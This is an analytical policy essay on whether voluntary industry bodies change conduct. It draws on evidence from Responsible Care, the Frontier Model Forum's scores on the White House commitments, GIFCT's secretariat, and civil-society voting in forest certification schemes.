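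King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic-release reports that plants had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members. This fits club theory, since they had the most to lose if the industry's reputation was bad. But firms that polluted more than comparable firms were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had the most to gain from a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. A member facing a lawsuit could also argue that it had followed accepted practice.

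Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative performance, or about a ninth of the typical spread in firms' yearly changes. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimate remained negative but was no longer significant. This second test has little power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than other firms.

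Emissions improvements sped up mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the programme look very successful, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed to non-members' improvement by drawing public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members misses some of its benefit.

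### Correcting for who joined

Selection effects could bias these comparisons either way. Firms that were going to clean up anyway might join for the credit, but firms that find pollution hard to reduce might join for help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. An earlier draft uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining takes less extra work because Dow has to do some of the clean-up anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed there. Pressure on a firm's other plants can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, because it affects whether a plant is in the programme but does not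 directly affect how much that plant pollutes.

Their published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, plants owned by members released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. All plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set members' plants back roughly four years. Their pollution relative to output was 15.1 per cent higher.

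The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution intensity in only some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that what happens at one plant does not affect pollution at another, but plants with the same owner share managers and habits. If careless management caused the trouble in New Jersey, it could also raise pollution in Louisiana, and the estimate would wrongly include that increase in the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this kind of problem and repeated the analysis with other instruments, which makes it less likely that shared management explains the whole result.

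The most plausible reason joining would make a company pollute more is that it relieved the company of outside pressure. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major industry crisis and fell once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Other changes in those years may have contributed, but this evidence suggests that the programme gave companies the shared protection they had joined for. Members that received this protection whether or not they cut pollution had less reason to cut it.

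Accidents are an exception to this poor record. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. An explosion harms the company's own workers and equipment, while neighbours bear most of the damage from routine emissions. A club that shares methods can help members do what already benefits them, even if it has no power to punish. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to stop thieves from copying their models, but they bear only a small part of the harm if a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital.

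### Adding outside auditors

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and had to renew their certificates every three years. In the worked example's terms, this should have raised p.

In a preliminary draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) used a difference-in-differences method to estimate how certification affected members' emissions. They measured how members' emissions changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new national law. The estimated effect was a reduction, but it was statistically insignificant.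 Emissions were falling in both groups, and members' emissions remained higher throughout.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no statistically significant average effect on accidents, in a sample of 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. Two studies of different harms have therefore failed to detect an effect of certification, although this does not prove that there was none.

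The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a management system, with goals, procedures and reviews, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Such an audit makes it harder for a company to operate without a system, but does little to catch one whose system works poorly. The programme may also have had less to add as regulation grew. Vidovic and colleagues report that by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

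Other evidence on auditing is more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that members of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, complied better with government regulations. Government inspectors were already checking the same conduct, so these facilities faced a penalty that ISO 14001 itself could not impose.

King similarly argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks. Citing a federal report, he also writes that his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have helped bring about the audits, but the certification studies give little reason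 to think Responsible Care has achieved its promise.

### The White House commitments

No comparable record of conduct exists for AI companies. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, in which Frontier Model Forum members scored on average 34 points higher than the other signatories.

The study's 30 indicators come from eight broad promises, on subjects such as security, information sharing and research on social risks. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned the point if it publicly identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, did so.

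Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A different team might have given somewhat different scores, but such disagreement seems unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points between two groups of companies.

Company size doesn't explain the gap. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world and had the lowest score, 13 per cent. Nvidia scored 50 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic had far fewer employees than Apple, yet came first and second with 83 and 80 per cent.

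A company's line of business is a better explanation. The White House wrote the commitments with powerful generative models in mind, and Wang and colleagues note that some of them make little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. A company with no valuable model of its own has little to report about protecting one from theft. The scoring partly offset this by giving companies that made no audio or images full marks for labelling AI-generated content of those kinds. Cohere and Inflection both built language models but scored 43 and 37 per cent, so building a model was not enough for a high score. But a frontier developer faces more questions about dangerous capabilities, and so has more reason to publish answers. The Forum also admits only frontier developers. xAI, which might have served as a comparison, had not signed the commitments, so the study cannot separate the effect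 of membership from that of being a frontier developer.

Early signing explains less than it first appears to. Inflection was the only company that signed in July 2023 without being a Forum member, and it scored 37 per cent, below the September signers' average of 45 per cent. But one company is weak evidence, and Inflection is unusual because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, leaving Inflection with few people to document how it was keeping its promises.

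### Conduct or disclosure?

Forum members might behave the same as other companies but publish more about what they do. The study's figures allow a partial test of this. One of the eight commitments was to report publicly on a model's abilities, limits and risks, and seven indicators cover it. A company could keep this commitment only by publishing. The average scores for these seven indicators and for the other 23 are shown separately below.

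| Indicators | Forum members | Other companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74.4% | 40.7% | 33.8 points |
| 7 on public reporting | 81.0% | 54.3% | 26.7 points |
| Other 23 | 72.5% | 36.5% | 35.9 points |

Members did keep the promise to report publicly better on average, and a preference for secrecy does not excuse non-members' lower scores on that promise. But the two groups are no longer clearly separated on this measure. IBM and Nvidia, which are not members, each scored 86 per cent, the same as members Google and Amazon and higher than Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are also members and each scored 71 per cent.

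Those four companies with equal reporting scores still differed on the other 23 indicators, where Google and Amazon averaged 67 per cent and IBM and Nvidia averaged 41 per cent. This suggests that disclosure accounts for only part of the difference in companies' scores. The comparison is rough, since a company may describe its models in detail and say nothing about its security or its contacts with rivals.

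The Forum did not necessarily cause the rest. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, seven months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence of what companies had done since the start of 2023. Each scored 67 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for IBM, the highest-scoring non-member. Seven months of membership could hardly have produced that lead, so both companies were probably ahead when they joined. The four founders averaged 78 per cent, which could be because the benefits of membership build up over time, but could equally be because the most committed companies founded the Forum.

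The Forum could have raised its members' scores, for example by publishing technical reports, which Wang and colleagues point out are intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But those reports are public, so non-members could have used them too. Most of the gap probably existed before the Forum could have had any effect. Someone could test this by scoring the same companies' documents from before and after they joined, which is possible for Amazon and Meta because many of the documents are dated.

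The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had more than its share of heavy polluters, while the Forum has the companies with the best scores. One likely reason is that the Forum requires applicants to show a record on safety, whereas a chemical company could join the association by promising to adopt the codes. Another is that King and Lenox measured emissions, which firms had to report by law, while a careless AI company can score well by publishing excellent documents.

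### A small strict club or a broad lenient one?

A club's effect depends on how many members it has and how much each one changes its behaviour. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the conflict between attracting members and upholding standards, using voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The programmes that offered companies the most valuable relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the programmes' design, so a valuable reward is not enough on its own to attract many members.

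Suppose a strict club requires each member to reduce the harm it causes by 6 units. Five companies join, but three had already made the reduction, so the club reduces harm by 12 units. A lenient club asks for 1 unit and attracts eighteen companies, four of which had already complied. It reduces harm by 14 units if the other fourteen keep the rule, but by only 7 if half of them cheat. The lenient club can do more good, but it needs to monitor far more companies, and the record of Responsible Care suggests that members that cheat may cause more harm than they did before joining.

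The answer also depends on which companies cause the harm. In this example, a unit of harm counts the same whichever company causes it, but in practice a few developers build the models most likely to help someone make a weapon. A strict club that changed the conduct of two of them could achieve more than a lenient one that changed the conduct of fourteen makers of customer-service software. A small, strict club is the better choice for the most severe risks if it includes most of the frontier developers and checks what they do. Broad membership is better for spreading basic precautions that companies would want to take anyway, and the accident results suggest it can work without penalties.

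Members may keep a club smaller than would be best for the public. In *Green Clubs*, a formal model by van 't Veld and Kotchen, each new member dilutes the reputational value of membership for the others, while the public benefits from every additional company that meets the standard. Industry sponsorship can still be the best choice in the model, but only if monitoring is perfect, the government cannot control the club's size, and the public benefit is fairly low. Preventing catastrophes is a large public benefit, so the model gives little support for letting the existing members of a frontier AI body control admission.

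A body can avoid some of the conflict by publishing guidance for every developer but letting only those that pass regular checks call themselves members. The checks would have to cover what companies do, such as whether they delayed a release after a failed test. Certifying only that a company has a procedure for delaying releases would repeat the weakness of the chemical audits. Someone would also have to penalise companies that fail the checks or don't join. A federal regulator reinforced the peer pressure among nuclear operators, and governments, insurers or large customers could do the same for a body of AI developers.

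The Frontier Model Forum is small mainly because few companies build frontier models. Strict, continuing demands on members would justify such narrow coverage, but the Forum lacks these because it has published no checks on members after admission.

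## Does a permanent secretariat make a body more effective?

A safety body that wants to check its members after admission needs staff, whom it can borrow from those members or hire as a secretariat. In comparative studies, the initiatives that changed conduct most had several full-time staff, but researchers have not separated the effect of having staff from the effect of having the money to pay them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a company-run body that hired its own staff, began to consult more widely, but the same companies kept control.

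### What staff can do that delegates cannot

When company delegates change jobs, they take their knowledge of a body's past decisions with them. Permanent staff can keep a record of what each member promised to do and by when, so the body can still hold a company to its promises after a new delegate takes over.

Staff can also write the first draft of a standard. If one developer writes it, rival developers will search the draft for hidden advantages. They are less suspicious of a draft from the secretariat, but writing it gives the staff some power, because they choose which options the members discuss.

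Permanent staff can also help settle disputes between members. Suppose two developers disagree about whether a model must pass a safety test before employees use it or only before the public does. A delegate from a third company could mediate, but she has her own company's release schedule to protect. A staff member can ask each side privately what it would accept, then propose a compromise that neither side has to be seen offering.

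Members' employees are poorly placed to inspect one another's companies. If company A's engineer fails company B in the spring, B's engineer may fail A in the autumn, so both have a reason to be lenient. Permanent inspectors don't have this reason, because they don't work for a company that will be inspected in return. The nuclear operators' institute, for example, keeps permanent staff for its plant inspections.

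Finally, staff can collect confidential information that rivals will not share with each other. Suppose six developers suffered 2, 0, 5, 1, 3 and 1 attempted thefts of their models last year. All want to know whether attempts are becoming more common, but none wants to reveal its own number. Each sends its figure to the secretariat, which publishes only the total, 12. The company that reported 5 can work out that the other five had 7 between them, but not which of them had the most. The method would fail with only two members, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

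*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that the network could eventually have a clearing house for sharing information among governments. It cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent, crediting it with helping national financial intelligence units exchange information securely.

A body needs a secretariat when somebody has to understand confidential reports, ask the reporting company further questions and warn the other members the same day. It does not need one for a confidential task such as adding up reported thefts, which an outside accountant could do just as well.

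### How a secretariat can weaken a body

A secretariat funded by member fees is more secure with many payers than with the Frontier Model Forum's six. A body with sixty equal payers would lose less than 2 per cent of its income if one left. Pattberg and Widerberg found no single best funding model, but report that successful organisations have, for instance, limited the money they take from any one source. Multi-year commitments would also help, since a member that left over a dispute would still owe the remaining payments.

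Staff who have tested models at a member firm can notice when a safety report omits an unfavourable result, but they may also own shares in that firm or hope to work there again. A ban on hiring from members would prevent this conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A body could instead require new staff to sell their shares and keep them off cases involving their former employer for a few years.

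The staff also have an interest in the body's survival. If the body expels a member, it loses that member's fee, and if it closes an unproductive workstream, a colleague may lose their job. Staff who must justify their budget every year may prefer activities they can count, such as workshops, to a long argument with one company about its security.

Pattberg and Widerberg advise partnerships to limit their bureaucracy to essential coordination and to use existing institutions where they can. This is sensible for a body that exchanges knowledge, but one that inspects its members needs more staff, because inspection takes far more work than arranging meetings.

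### What the comparative studies found

Some of the most direct evidence comes from climate policy. In *Effective governance of transnational adaptation initiatives*, Dzebo (2019) examined 40 cross-border initiatives that help people and places adapt to climate change. He used documents and 31 interviews to score each initiative's output and outcome separately as high, medium or low. A government ministry using an initiative's planning tool to write legislation, for example, counted as an outcome because it was a change in conduct.

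Of the 40 initiatives, 25 scored high on output, but only 15 also scored high on outcome. All 15 had at least five full-time-equivalent staff, either in their own office or inside a larger organisation. The Global Alliance for Climate-Smart Agriculture had a high profile and was led by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but only some of that organisation's staff worked on it, and only for part of their time. Dzebo considers this lack of dedicated staff a reason for its limited effectiveness.

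However, having a secretariat did not always make a body effective. The Cities Climate Finance Leadership Alliance had a secretariat, several working groups and 40 member organisations, but its website showed no outputs.

All 15 successful initiatives had at least five staff, but Dzebo gives no matching figure for the 25 less successful ones, and the value of hiring depends heavily on that number. If 20 of them also had at least five staff, then 15 of the 35 initiatives with that many staff succeeded, or 43 per cent. If only five of them did, the success rate was 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.

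Age may explain part of the pattern. Fourteen of the 15 successful initiatives had been active since 2011 or earlier, more than five years before Dzebo finished entering all 40 initiatives into his database in the first half of 2017. Older initiatives have had more time to recruit people and to influence ministries. All 15 also had strategic plans and systems for monitoring and evaluation, so their staff may have mattered mainly because they wrote the plans and did the monitoring. Dzebo does not claim to have shown what made the initiatives succeed.

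The kind of work mattered too. Three of the four initiatives that mainly set standards scored high, as did eight of the 18 that mainly provided services such as funding. Those that mainly passed on knowledge were good at producing outputs but tended not to change conduct. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs resemble this last kind of work, so more staff might produce more briefs without changing conduct.

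Only three of the 15 successful initiatives had binding rules, and in another three the rules were contingent, although the article's abstract names binding rules among the main reasons for success. Success without binding rules may not carry over to voluntary AI bodies, because adaptation initiatives often offer cities and farmers help that they want, while an AI safety body may have to ask a company to postpone a profitable product.

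Pattberg and Widerberg give figures for about 340 partnerships registered after the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. The figures, from a 2012 analysis by Pattberg and colleagues, cover more cases but measure only output. About 30 per cent of the partnerships seemed to have staff, 23 per cent had office space and 15 per cent showed a budget plan.

These percentages imply that about 100 partnerships had visible staff and about 205 had measurable output. At least 100 partnerships therefore produced something without visible staff, so a partnership does not need a secretariat to produce output. The figures depend on what each partnership disclosed, and a partnership without staff may have nobody to update its website.

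Szulecki and colleagues drew on the same database and credited the success of energy partnerships mainly to their structures and procedures. Their case studies covered five partnerships that appeared the most effective and five that were modestly successful. Formal organisation is a broader category than having staff, and the study judged effectiveness by whether a partnership's output fitted its declared function. It therefore supports the claim that organised partnerships deliver what they promised, but not the claim that they change how others behave.

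*Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2017) assessed 109 climate initiatives for four features, namely targets for reducing emissions, incentives to reduce them, a baseline, and procedures for monitoring, reporting and verification. About half had none of the four. These criteria measure design rather than output or outcome, and none concerns staff, so the study is less informative about secretariats than its size suggests. A secretariat could run the monitoring, but it could not supply a target that the members had refused to set.

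The political scientist Oliver Westerwinter compiled the other dataset, which covers 636 initiatives created between 1885 and 2017. According to the project description, *Related projects*, it maps the initiatives' subjects, functions, participants and institutional design. In one analysis of the data, intergovernmental organisations with larger secretariats took part in more initiatives. That result concerns participation, not what the initiatives achieve. The dataset also includes only initiatives with a government or an intergovernmental organisation as a partner, so a body run by companies alone, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would not qualify.

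### Staff or money?

As with the energy partnerships, wealthy backers could explain much of the link between staff and success. International organisations led eight of Dzebo's 15 successful initiatives and non-governmental organisations led six, and most of them had close ties to a large donor. For instance, the Rockefeller Foundation supported two networks of cities, and the German and US governments supported a network that helps countries plan for climate change. Such backers can also help an initiative gain access to ministers.

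100 Resilient Cities, one of the Rockefeller networks, had staff but still depended on the foundation for money, and it closed in 2019 after the foundation ended its funding.

A convincing test would compare similar bodies, some of which were given a secretariat for reasons unrelated to their prospects and without extra money for projects. None of these studies could do that. Even so, it would be odd if dedicated staff made no difference to tasks like inspection, which somebody has to do every week. The evidence is good enough to justify hiring a few people, but not to predict how much they will improve a body's results.

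### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Comparing one body before and after it hires staff avoids some of these problems. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of terrorist images and videos. A company can use a hash to find copies of a file on its own service without receiving the original, and it decides whether to remove them. In 2017 the four companies formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to coordinate this and related work, and at first their own employees ran it.

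On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. GIFCT's member companies shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions, because small edits could defeat the matching. Under pressure from governments, the companies announced in September 2019 that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff. Nicholas Rasmussen, a former director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, became its first executive director in 2020.

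GIFCT also gained an Independent Advisory Committee. Its first members included academics, people from civil society, and officials from seven governments, the United Nations and the European Union. The committee could advise on priorities, but the founding companies kept the seats on the operating board, which controlled the budget and chose the executive director.

The new staff did work that the companies had neglected. They organised working groups with outside experts and commissioned an assessment of GIFCT's effects on human rights, which GIFCT published in 2021. The database had largely followed a United Nations sanctions list dominated by groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so it covered far-right attackers poorly. In 2021 GIFCT widened its criteria to include material such as attackers' manifestos. Membership also grew beyond the largest platforms.

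But the companies had built GIFCT's best-known product, its database of hashes, without a secretariat. It held about 200,000 hashes in 2019 and about 300,000 by mid-2020, when Rasmussen was only starting. The companies had also agreed an emergency procedure before he arrived, and used it after an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019. Borrowed employees could evidently run a technical project that all the companies wanted, but they were less likely to invite criticism of it.

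It is harder to say whether the change reduced the spread of terrorist videos. In May 2022 a gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch, which stopped the stream within two minutes. GIFCT activated its emergency procedure, but a copy on another site, Streamable, still drew more than three million views. Twitch's speed probably owed more to its own moderators than to GIFCT's staff. A new law also complicates the comparison, because from June 2022 authorities in the European Union could order platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour.

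Critics object to the model as well as its results. Human Rights Watch and other groups wrote to Rasmussen in July 2020 that governments on the advisory committee might use GIFCT to press for content removals outside the law. They also worried that outsiders could not inspect the database and that companies might delete evidence of war crimes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned the same year of "content cartels", in which platforms make decisions together and no single company has to answer for them. A secretariat can publish more about such decisions only if its board allows it.

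GIFCT's board also continued to decide who could join. WIRED reported in 2024 that TikTok had failed to gain membership and that X, formerly Twitter, had left the board. Legal independence had given GIFCT its own employees and bank account, but the companies kept the power to exclude a competitor.

### Rotating, hosted and permanent secretariats

A body that wants staff still has to decide who employs them. Governments faced this choice with the series of AI summits that started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and with the network of AI safety institutes, both of which began without a permanent office. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares options for the summits, and *Safer together*, an article by the non-profit The Future Society, does the same for the network. The table combines their main points.

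| Arrangement | How it works | Advantages | Weaknesses | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | Each host's team does the work, then hands over | Cheap; each host can shape the agenda | Lost records; shifting priorities | G7 |
| Small permanent core | A few staff stay while hosts change | Some continuity; hosts keep their freedom | Needs steady funding and coordination | OECD's support for the G20 |
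| Fixed in one country | One member houses a permanent office | Stable planning; established local contacts | Host may dominate | World Bank |
| Hosted by an international organisation | Staff work inside an existing institution | Legal protection; structured funding | Slow procedures; distrust among countries outside the institution | OECD or United Nations |

Velasco and colleagues recommend a small permanent core team for the summits. They argue that heads of government put effort into a summit partly because it reflects the host country's priorities, and that a powerful secretariat could weaken that motive. Without any staff, however, nobody is responsible for tracking last year's promises. They would let the core team grow if the summits took on more subjects or members.

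Adan and colleagues propose a similar mixture for the network, which had no secretariat in 2024. The British and American institutes did most of the organising that year, with help from other agencies. Under the proposal, the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent posts, and one to three other members would join them in rotation. This would reflect the work the two institutes were already doing, but it would also make continuity depend on the policies of two governments. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission.

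Rotating the secretariat among members is a worse choice for competing companies than for governments that organise a summit, because each company would hold its rivals' confidential reports during its year running the office. Rotating the chair of the board is less risky, as long as permanent staff keep the files.

The evidence on whether a body benefits from being hosted by a larger organisation is mixed. Dzebo found no difference in effectiveness between independent initiatives and those hosted by an international organisation, though one of his interviewees said that their work would not have existed without the host's money and knowledge. Pattberg and Widerberg, reviewing earlier studies, favour a formal organisation with full-time staff over a loose network with a hosted secretariat. The two findings are compatible if effectiveness depends on having full-time staff, since a host may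 provide a dedicated team or only one person for a few hours a week.

The Global Partnership on AI shows how a hosted secretariat can struggle. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020 to connect AI research with policy, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) housed its secretariat. Velasco and colleagues cite this as an example of a formal secretariat, the type they expect to give the strongest continuity. But Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) reports that the founders tried to attract members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work.

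The partnership had problems besides funding. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw its expert groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. The experts expected to recommend policy, while several governments wanted them only to develop practical tools. The partnership still grew to 29 members, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, which was expected to bring steadier funding and a clearer role.

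Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $3 million in 2025 was well below that, although a body with six corporate members needs less diplomacy and translation. For an industry body, the five-year guarantee may be more useful advice than the amount, because it would let staff investigate a member without putting next year's salaries at risk.

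## Do standards get stronger when civil society has a vote?

A secretariat can enforce only the rules that a body's voting members adopt. In forestry and the garment trade, companies facing similar problems could choose between a body in which civil society shared the vote and one that the industry controlled. The bodies with shared votes wrote stricter rules, but it is less clear that they did more good. Several careful studies detected no effect of forest certification on deforestation, and the company-run garment scheme cut off a larger share of its factories than its rival did.

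### The argument for a vote

People outside a company's management often know things that managers don't, or would rather not reveal. On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. A bank and some shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in despite their worries, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked two of its factories shortly before. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) argues that the workers lacked a collective voice with which to refuse unsafe work. If people like these workers help to write a safety standard, they can add what auditors miss.

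The usual objection to giving civil society a vote is that outsiders lack technical knowledge. Few rights groups, for example, could judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour in an AI model works. This is a good reason to leave test methods to specialists, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders from deciding how much danger is acceptable, which is not a technical question. However, a body can learn about problems outsiders have noticed through a hotline or a public consultation, so the need for that information does not by itself justify giving them a vote.

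Civil society groups can block a weak rule only if they have a vote, and companies that need their votes have to offer them something in return. But each additional group with a veto makes agreement slower. If companies also have a veto, they can block a stricter rule as easily as civil society can block a weaker one, which makes the body's original text hard to change.

Outsiders' consent can also make a scheme more credible, because companies have an obvious interest in praising their own rules. In a lawsuit that a labour rights group brought against Walmart in California in 2007, the company acknowledged that its code of conduct for suppliers existed to protect its reputation, which meant that workers had no standing to sue under it. Approval from a critic who was free to refuse is better evidence that a code protects people other than the company.

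However, if outsiders demand more than their approval is worth to companies, the companies can leave for an easier scheme or start one. Outsiders who expect this may moderate their demands, so the possibility of companies leaving can weaken the rules even if none do.

### How the Forest Stewardship Council votes

Environmental groups led the founding of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. The FSC sets rules for managing forests, and independent certifiers audit each forest against them. Wood from a forest that passes can carry the FSC label.

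FSC members join an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, divided equally between members from the global North and South. According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion passes only if more than half of each chamber's voting power is present and the motion wins both a majority in every chamber and two thirds of all votes. Abstentions count towards the quorum but not towards the result.

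Suppose every member votes on a motion to ban a pesticide. All the environmental and social members support it, but only 45 per cent of the economic chamber does. Overall support is (100 + 100 + 45) ÷ 3, or about 82 per cent, but the motion fails because it lacks a majority in the economic chamber. If economic support rises to 51 per cent, the motion passes as long as the other two chambers average about 75 per cent. A motion that wins 60 per cent in every chamber also fails, because it falls short of two thirds overall.

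Rule changes require a majority in every chamber, so neither companies nor civil society can change the rules alone. Without this requirement, the social and environmental chambers, which together have two thirds of the votes, could impose rules on companies if they voted unanimously.

European forestry associations established the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999 as a more flexible alternative to the FSC. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) report in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* that the PEFC's votes belong to national governing bodies and international members, many of them closely aligned with the industry. The PEFC endorses standards that national bodies write, whereas the FSC sets a worldwide minimum. In the United States, the main trade association of the timber and paper companies founded another alternative,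 the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

### How strict the rules became

Researchers used to disagree about whether competing forest schemes were becoming stricter, laxer or more alike. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) traced much of the disagreement to different meanings of "strict". They distinguish scope, the range of issues a standard addresses; prescriptiveness, how far it requires something definite; and performance level, how much it requires. For example, a standard may mention streams without requiring anything definite, require loggers to leave a strip of trees along the banks, or set the width of that strip at 10 or 30 metres.

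Judge-Lord and his co-authors compared the FSC's American standard with the SFI's from 2008 to 2016, using a list of 48 social and environmental issues from a US Green Building Council report. The two standards had a similar scope, which hardly changed. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so to a greater extent, which widened the gap between them. The table gives some of the differences that Judge-Lord and his colleagues describe.

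| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy that commits the company to respecting their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Mapping and conservation; no felling of the oldest surviving trees | Support for conservation programmes |
| Clearing forest for other uses | Forbidden, except in limited areas with lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
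| Endangered species | Survey for them, or assume they are present | Protection at known sites |
| Wages | A written commitment to follow the law and prevailing wages | Training on wage rules |

The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may even have helped them. We would expect this if the SFI's voters have to pay to follow its rules and many of the FSC's voters do not.

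The comparison covers only the written rules, not how well auditors apply them. It also cannot separate the effect of the FSC's voting system from the effect of its origins. Environmental groups founded the FSC, and they might have written demanding rules under almost any voting system.

Strictness also varies within the FSC. *Differences that 'matter'?*, a comparison of standards for protecting streams, found the FSC's strictest rules in British Columbia. In the American Southeast, it found the FSC's rules comparable to the SFI's, and both make the state's guidelines mandatory. Most certification standards closely resembled government policy, so a civil-society vote may add less where local law requires little.

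### Whether competition raised the industry's rules

The SFI became more prescriptive while the FSC was competing with it, perhaps partly because buyers could point to a stricter label. But nobody knows what the SFI would have done without a rival. For example, both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and his co-authors could not tell whether one was copying the other or both were responding to something else.

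Competition evidently didn't weaken the FSC's written rules, but it limited how much forest the FSC covered. By 2019 the PEFC had certified 320 million hectares and the FSC just over 200 million, although many forests have both certificates.

Companies sometimes adopt a stricter scheme even when they have an easier one. Chile's large plantation companies first resisted the FSC and, with government help, developed their own certificate, CERTFOR. Major companies later adopted the FSC's as well. *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* found that both schemes promoted compliance with the law, while the FSC also encouraged improvements beyond legal requirements and deepened changes that CERTFOR had started. Neither scheme resolved long-standing conflicts over Indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

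An industry can also weaken its own scheme without appearing to. *Inside the Velvet Glove* examines Towards Sustainable Mining, a programme in the Canadian mining industry. When companies began to benefit less from taking part, the programme survived by becoming less strict in some respects and stricter in others. A count of new requirements would not reveal a weakening like this if the relaxed requirements were the most expensive to meet.

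### Strict rules and standing forests

The FSC's founders wanted above all to slow tropical deforestation. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter tested whether FSC certification had done so in Mexico in a 2015 working paper, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, which Blackman and colleagues published in revised form in 2018. Using yearly data on clearing in individual forests from 2001 to 2012, they compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones, and each forest with its own earlier record, because well-run forests are more likely to seek certification.

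The study could not detect any effect of certification on deforestation. It tested for changes before certification, soon after it and years later, in different regions and among forests that used selective logging. Most estimates suggested slightly more clearing, but the increases were not statistically significant. The study could not measure degradation, in which a forest loses trees but remains a forest, and careful logging may reduce degradation more than it reduces clearing.

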